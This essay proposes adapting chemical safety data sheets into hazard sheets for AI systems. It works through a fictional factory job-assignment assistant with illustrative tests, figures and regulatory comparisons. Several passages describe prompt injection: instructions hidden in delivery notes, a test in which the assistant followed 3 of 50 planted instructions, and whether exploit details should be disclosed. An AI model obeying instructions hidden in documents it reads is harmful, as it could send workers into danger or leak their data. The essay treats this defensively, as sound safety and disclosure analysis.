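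Chemical companies have sometimes hidden what they knew. According to the Elicitation essay, DuPont toxicologists found signs in about 1961 that low doses of PFAS, now known as "forever chemicals", enlarged rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence of harm. A duty to disclose is most useful when the supplier has such evidence, and less useful for hazards that AI developers don't understand either. *AI Regulation*, a legal paper from Stanford, argues that disclosure rules may demand information that developers can't collect and agencies lack the expertise to verify.

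Companies in both industries also build products from other firms' components. A small company may sell a recruitment assistant based on a model it can't inspect. AlgoSoc argues that certifying such models can't solve the problem, because the risks usually emerge in use. A hazard class would be less ambitious than a certificate, since it would identify a danger without guaranteeing anything else. But the small company couldn't use the chemical rule for mixtures, because no formula adds up the hazards of a model and the software around it. The company would have to test the combination, as Napp should have done.

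Harm from AI may also be slow to appear. In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared AI in healthcare to asbestos, because it spreads without anyone deciding to install it and may have hidden effects that people regret once it is hard to remove (reported in Mathias 2019, *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*). The Elicitation essay gives the example of software that consistently ranks some job candidates slightly lower. No single decision looks wrong, but the effect accumulates. Data sheets have dealt poorly with delayed effects, so this likeness is more a warning than an argument for copying them.

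Finally, employers control much of workers' exposure to both chemicals and AI systems. With AI, they choose the system, decide what to connect it to, set the pace of work, and can decide not to use it at all. Sadowski suggests asking whether a camera that recognises people near dangerous machinery is any safer than a laser curtain or a door with a switch. This is similar to asking whether a toxic solvent can be replaced with a safer one.

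### Which hazards could have fixed classes now

The objections are strongest for hazards that depend on a user's purpose or an employer's decisions, and weaker where someone can check a fact about the system's design or where another field already has suitable classes.

| Hazard | Fixed class now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury by equipment that the AI controls | Yes | The equipment already has known hazards |
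| Toxic molecules designed by AI | Yes, for each molecule | The GHS classes apply, though predictions may be uncertain |
| Acting without human approval, such as making payments | Yes | A fact about the system's design |
| Obeying instructions hidden in emails or documents | Yes, for exposure to such attacks | The developer knows whether outsiders' text can reach the model |
| Changing after delivery | Yes | A fact about the system's design |
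| Content that is harmful in any context | Yes, if a test finds it | A clean test doesn't prove its absence |
| Errors in a defined task, such as reading scans | Only for a tested version and use | Error rates depend on the cases |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Provisionally | Tests and abilities change quickly |
| Stress, loss of skills and excessive work pace | No | They depend on how the employer organises work |
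| Misuse of ordinary output, such as phishing emails | No | The output looks the same as harmless output |

Acting without approval could also have severity categories. A system that only drafts emails would be in the mildest category, one that sends them after a person agrees would be in the next, and one that makes payments on its own would be in the most severe. If nearly every AI agent ended up in that last category, buyers would learn little from it. A regulator could avoid this by separating reversible actions, such as moving a file, from irreversible ones, such as publishing a customer's medical records.

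## A hazard sheet for one AI system, section by section

Suppose a factory that makes cleaning products buys an AI assistant that sends workers their next job by phone and answers their questions. Sadowski uses a very similar system as an example of software that can get someone hurt even though it has no physical parts, because workers may be handling dangerous machinery or chemicals when they follow its instructions.

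Three companies share responsibility for the assistant. A model developer makes the general-purpose model that produces the text. A supplier builds the assistant on that model, adding a phone app, its own instructions and a way to search the factory's documents. The factory decides which jobs the assistant may hand out. The example is fictional, and every entry, test result and number on the sheet is illustrative.

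### Which chemical headings to keep

Four of the 16 chemical headings carry over almost unchanged, nine need a new meaning, and three have no use here.

| Chemical heading | Decision | Illustrative entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Keep | Factory assistant, version 3.2. For packing and cleaning jobs, not repairs. Supplier's telephone number, open 24 hours |
| 2. Hazard(s) identification | Keep | In full below |
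| 3. Composition/information on ingredients | Translate: model and data | Name and version of the underlying model; the factory's job list, data sheets and shift rota |
| 4. First-aid measures | Translate: stopping and reporting | In full below |
| 5. Fire-fighting measures | Drop | None |
| 6. Accidental release measures | Translate: wrong messages and leaked data | How to cancel a job already sent to 40 phones; whom to tell if workers' records leak |
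| 7. Handling and storage | Translate: setting up | Do not connect to machine controls |
| 8. Exposure controls/personal protection | Translate: human checks | A supervisor approves every job with corrosives. In a trial, supervisors caught 14 of 20 planted mistakes |
| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Translate: technical limits | English and Polish only. Machine status arrives up to ten minutes late |
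| 10. Stability and reactivity | Translate: changes and connections | The version changes only when the factory accepts a new one. Not tested with other scheduling software |
| 11. Toxicological information | Translate: test results | In full below |
| 12. Ecological information | Drop | None |
| 13. Disposal considerations | Translate: ending use | Supplier deletes workers' records within 30 days |
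| 14. Transport information | Drop | None |
| 15. Regulatory information | Keep | Rules on managing workers and on personal data |
| 16. Other information | Keep | Issued 1 December 2026. Replaces the sheet for version 3.1. List of changes |

Some buyers will want to know how much energy the assistant uses, but this can go in the purchasing documents. The sheet then has 13 headings, and nothing in the comprehension tests suggests that workers would miss the other three. The first four keep their numbers, so a safety officer used to chemical sheets would still turn to section 4 when something goes wrong.

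In section 8, the trial result matters as much as the instruction, because without the result the instruction would be untested advice, like the glove recommendation for dimethylmercury.

Much of the United Nations guidance on writing chemical sheets applies unchanged to AI hazard sheets. Writers should make the issue date obvious, state which version the sheet replaces, and number the pages in a form such as "page 1 of 3", so that readers can tell if one is missing. They should avoid phrases such as "harmless" and "safe under most conditions of use", and include a short summary from which a non-expert can identify every hazard.

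The guidance lets a chemical supplier use the same sheet for several minor variants of a product. That would have to change for the assistant, because each version needs its own sheet.

### Three entries in full

Before clearing a jam, factory workers lock the machine off, which means cutting its power and padlocking the switch so nobody can restart it. The assistant is not connected to the padlocks.

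> Section 2. Hazards (illustrative)
>
> - Acts without approval (category 2 of 4). It sends jobs to phones, but a supervisor can cancel them.
> - Cannot detect whether a machine is locked off. Check the lock yourself before you reach in.
> - May give wrong advice about gloves, mixing or spills. Follow the drum's label and data sheet.
> - Reads delivery notes from other companies. Someone could hide instructions in one.
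> - No information on how well it answers questions in languages other than English and Polish.

The first and fourth hazards could have standard wording, because each depends on a fact about the design that a regulator can check. On this invented scale, category 1 covers actions that nobody can undo, and category 4 covers drafts that a person has to send. Printing "2 of 4" shows readers where the category falls on the scale, as one chemist wanted chemical sheets to do.

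The supplier has to write the other warnings itself, so the wording could easily become technical. "Check the lock yourself before you reach in" has a Flesch-Kincaid reading grade of 2.3. "The system lacks telemetry on machine isolation status" also has eight words, but its grade is 12.6 and it contains no instruction.

> Section 4. Stopping and reporting (illustrative)
>
> 1. Stop the job. You do not need permission.
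> 2. If someone is hurt, call the first-aider on 4400.
> 3. Tap "Pause". Your line will get no more jobs from the assistant.
> 4. Tell the shift supervisor, who will give out jobs from the printed list.
> 5. Keep the message. The supervisor will report it to the supplier, with the version number.

As with chemical first aid, an untrained person has to be able to follow these steps. The United Nations also asks chemical suppliers to state any limits on the emergency number, such as office hours, which night-shift workers need to know before an accident.

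Steps 3 and 5 resemble a duty that EU employers will have under the AI Act. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-Risk AI*, an employer with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or rights must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor.

Step 4 will work only if the factory can still run without the assistant. Supervisors who have not planned a shift for two years may struggle to do it from a printed list, so the factory should practise.

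> **Section 11. Test results (illustrative).** In October 2026, testers gave version 3.2 of the assistant 2,000 questions that workers had asked at three packing plants. It answered 38 wrongly, and six of those answers could have caused an injury by giving bad advice on gloves or mixing. It also followed 3 of the 50 hidden instructions that testers planted in delivery notes. The tests did not cover plants that use strong acids.

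Six dangerous answers in 2,000 is a rate of 0.3%. If 200 workers each ask two questions a day, the factory should expect 1.2 dangerous answers a day. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 2.6 a day, assuming the factory's questions are similar to those in the test. Since all six dangerous answers concerned gloves or mixing, the factory could block questions on those subjects and send workers to the drum's label instead.

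### What each company has to supply

No single company has all the facts about even one of these hazards.

| Company | What it can report about dangerous safety advice (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model gives dangerous answers to 2% of workplace safety questions when it has no document to consult |
| Supplier | The assistant searches the factory's data sheets first, which reduces the rate to 0.3% |
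| Factory | The assistant cannot read 30 of the factory's 240 data sheets, which are scanned images. On questions about those products, 12 of 300 answers were dangerous, or 4% |

If 40 of the day's 400 questions are about the unreadable sheets, the factory should expect 1.6 dangerous answers from those and about 1.1 from the rest, for a total of 2.7. That is more than twice what the supplier's figure implies. Neither the supplier nor the model developer could have found this problem, because neither has seen the factory's filing system.

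The model developer's figure would be hard to obtain today. The EU's voluntary *Model Documentation Form* lists items for companies building on a model. These include the model's name and release date, the largest input it accepts, and descriptions of its architecture (20 words recommended) and its uses (200 words recommended). The form has no heading for hazards and no field for test results. Developers report their measures against bias in the training data only to the authorities.

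The developer may describe either the system's intended uses or its restricted ones, while a chemical sheet should list both. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that documentation should cover the aspects of AI development that matter most for its real-world impact. For this supplier, that would mean covering dangerous answers and hidden instructions rather than architecture.

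The supplier can ask the model developer for more information. The EU code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, commits developers who sign it to give companies, on request, the information about capabilities and limitations they need for their own products. Developers must reply within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Bartlo Packaging was still waiting for an answer about its insecticide 15 months after it first asked, so a deadline is an improvement. But the supplier still has to think of the right question. For an AI hazard sheet, the model developer should have to report the main hazards without being asked, and the supplier should have to pass that part on unaltered.

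The factory also has to test how the assistant assigns jobs. It could run the assistant for two weeks without letting it send anything, while supervisors hand out work as before and review its suggestions. Suppose the assistant suggests 1,500 jobs and supervisors reject nine as unsafe, seven of them in the first ten minutes of a shift. The cause is the delay in machine status listed in section 9. The factory could ban the assistant from assigning jobs during those ten minutes.

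A test like this can't show whether the assistant will wear people out. For that, Sadowski recommends watching how people work with the system, talking to them and surveying them. The factory might find that jobs arrive so quickly that nobody takes a proper break, and limit the number of jobs per hour.

These local findings could go on a one-page supplement to the supplier's sheet, with the factory's emergency number and the name of the person who can switch the assistant off. Many employers would probably not write one voluntarily, since fewer than half of the companies in the Irish chemical survey had completed risk assessments. But the supplier could program the assistant, unlike a chemical drum, to send no jobs until the factory had filled in the page. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would block the release of an AI system if its documentation lacked a security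 contact. A careless employer could still type nonsense, so inspectors would have to read some of the pages.

### Features to copy, change or avoid

| Feature | Verdict | Finding from the chemical evidence | On an AI hazard sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Copy | EU suppliers failed to provide a sheet in only about 4% of inspected cases | No sale or use without a sheet |
| Fixed headings | Copy | The United States took more than 28 years to impose a layout after letting suppliers choose | Set the headings when the duty begins |
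| Fixed phrases | Copy, where criteria exist | Two thirds of Canadian sheets had unsuitable vocabulary, which suppliers mostly choose themselves | Start with a few checkable hazards |
| One-screen label | Change | Students found facts faster and more accurately on a label than in a sheet | Show only the warning for the current job |
| Training | Change | Nearly all of Phillips's workers had training on the sheets, and they still missed a third of the content | Practise catching the system's mistakes |
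| Short peer-reviewed card | Change | Laboratory staff responded correctly more often with one page (85%) than with the full sheet (60%) | One card for each widely used model |
| Updating within a set time | Change | Only about a fifth of the sheets on file in US workplaces date from after the 2024 rule | New sheet before the new version starts |
| Author qualifications | Avoid for now | The EU requires a competent author, and about a third of sheets still fail inspection | Name a responsible person |
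| Independent checking | Change | Inspectors found incorrect or implausible information in 27% of EU sheets | Repeat some of the supplier's tests |
| Comprehension testing before adoption | Change | Regulators adopted the 16 sections although a similar layout had come last in Phillips's trial | Test draft layouts on workers first |

A legal duty should cover the factory as well as the supplier. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a government register of the most powerful models and want companies to check that any such model they use is registered. Under a similar rule for hazard sheets, a supplier that didn't provide one would lose its customers, which may worry it more than a fine.

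American courts might expect suppliers to warn customers even before a specific law requires it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A supplier who knows that its assistant can't detect a locked machine could add a warning at almost no cost.

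A phone can also improve on the chemical label, which shows every warning all the time, by showing only the warnings that apply to the job. The app could show "Check the lock before you reach in" when a job involves a machine, and "Use the drum's label to choose gloves" when it involves a drum. Workers will probably start tapping past a warning they see 50 times a day, so the supplier should limit these warnings to jobs where a mistake could injure someone.

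The factory could include a few unsafe jobs in a training shift and see who refuses them. It should also include some safe jobs that look odd. Sadowski points out that people can trust an algorithm too little as well as too much, and a worker who rejects a correct spill warning may also get hurt.

An International Chemical Safety Card can serve every supplier of a substance. Hundreds of suppliers may build different AI assistants, but many of them will use the same few models. Independent experts could write a card for each of those models, and every supplier using that model could attach it. The experts would have to finish within weeks, before the developer replaced the model.

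The deadlines for updating chemical sheets are too slow for AI. American suppliers have three months to make updates, so if an assistant changed every month, workers' sheets could be three versions behind. The twice-yearly review that McKernon and colleagues propose for their register would be slower still. A factory should get the new sheet before it accepts a new version. If someone finds a hazard in a version already in use, the supplier should warn every factory within days, which is easy when the product is already connected to their phones. Companies that sign the EU code keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release, and suppliers of assistants could do the same with their sheets.

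The case against requiring qualified authors is weaker than the case against the other options rejected in the table, such as letting suppliers choose their own headings. The United Nations wants authors of chemical sheets to attend refresher courses, which probably do some good. But there is no established course in AI hazards, and a rushed certificate could keep out small suppliers without making the sheets more accurate. A regulator should reconsider the requirement once such a course exists.

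A supplier may also lack someone who understands factories. Bierbrier and Jetha (2026), in *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle*, find that AI development makes limited use of workplace health and safety expertise. Sadowski and Howard describe joint evaluations by developers and safety staff, as well as independent audits and certification. Joint evaluation seems the most useful of these for writing the sheet, since a safety officer would ask about the padlocks right away. It can't replace an outside check, because both parties may want the assistant put into use.

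To test draft layouts, the United Nations recommends recruiting 100 literate factory workers for the simulated task and, where resources allow, another 100 who cannot read. It rules out university students, who took part in many of the earlier studies. If the test needs translating, two people should translate it independently and two others should translate those versions back into English, aiming for errors below 5%.

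Even this would detect only large differences. If 50 workers read each of two drafts and about 65% answered correctly, a test using the United Nations' statistical settings would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 percentage points. The one-page sheet had roughly that advantage in the Korean laboratories. A regulator who wanted to choose between two good drafts would need several hundred workers.

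Industry has tested a symbol in this way. Researchers used the United Nations' method in several countries to test a "keep out of reach of children" pictogram for household products, and found that 88.6% of people understood it and fewer than 1% misread it in a dangerous way.

### Objections to a mandatory sheet

The sheet could become another form that people complete but don't act on. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though the industry formally complied with requirements. They still favour more documentation, and point to aviation, where software developers must keep records throughout a program's life and authorities audit them.

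The aviation example supports having someone outside the company check the records. A sheet that no one checks could easily end up like Japan's compliance procedures. An inspector at the cleaning-products factory could simply ask three workers to pause the assistant. If none of them can, the factory has failed to communicate section 4, even if the sheet is complete.

Paperwork also costs money, though less than testing would, and small suppliers have fewer customers to spread the cost across. In its response to a survey on the EU code, the technology trade group ACT (2024) warned that extensive documentation could burden small and medium-sized companies most, but gave no figures. If the first sheet takes 40 hours to write and each monthly update takes four, a supplier would spend 88 hours in the first year. That is 22 hours per customer for a supplier with four customers, and about 13 minutes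 per customer for one with 400.

ACT suggests ready-made templates and lighter rules that depend on a company's size and the model's risk. Templates are a good idea, and software could fill in much of an update. Lighter rules for small companies are harder to defend, because a worker can lose a hand following instructions from a small company's assistant as easily as from a large one's. It would be better to ask for less when the hazard is smaller, so a tool that only translates the canteen menu might need half a page.

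A sheet might also make people feel safer than they are. A worker who sees five hazards listed may assume there are no others, which is why the United Nations wants sheet writers to distinguish "no information" from a negative test result. Wording can't solve the whole problem, so trials like the one outlined for nurses should check for this effect.

Managers may feel reassured too. Once a supplier has printed "Check the lock yourself", it may feel less pressure to connect the assistant to the locks, and the factory may blame an injured worker for ignoring the warning. Sadowski lists shifting blame from developers to human operators among the hazards of these systems. Section 2 should therefore explain why each serious hazard remains. If the reason is that connecting the assistant to the locks would cost £5,000, the buyer can ask for the connection instead of relying on the warning.

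AI changes quickly, so a regulator might mandate the wrong format, which is a reason to mandate as little as possible. In the GHS, criteria can change while the headings stay the same. Chemical suppliers can also use section 2 to list hazards that have no official class, such as dust explosions. An AI sheet with a similar space could include a new kind of failure years before regulators agreed on a phrase for it.

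Adding a forgotten heading later would be expensive, so the regulator could first try the headings in one industry for two or three years.

Finally, a published list of weaknesses could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose "open design and closed exploit details". Developers would publish their test methods, but share their filters' thresholds and the prompts that defeated the system only through trusted channels. Their software can produce a public and an internal version of the same card. The EU code has a similar division, since anyone who receives a developer's model documentation must protect its confidential information.

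They base their confidence on open-source software, where publishing the code helped people find and repair flaws faster. Although they work for Red Hat, which sells open-source software, their argument has merit. It works less well when nobody can repair the flaw before announcing it, as a developer can with a faulty line of code. A model may remain vulnerable to hidden instructions for as long as anyone uses it.

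The public warning about the factory assistant would be of little help to an attacker, who could already guess that software that reads delivery notes might follow instructions in them. The sheet doesn't include the wording that worked in three of the 50 tests. Disclosure is harder when the supplier needs a month to fix a new flaw. The supplier could keep the details secret for that month, but it should immediately tell factories to stop the assistant from reading delivery notes. Workers and managers can take that precaution without knowing how the attack works.
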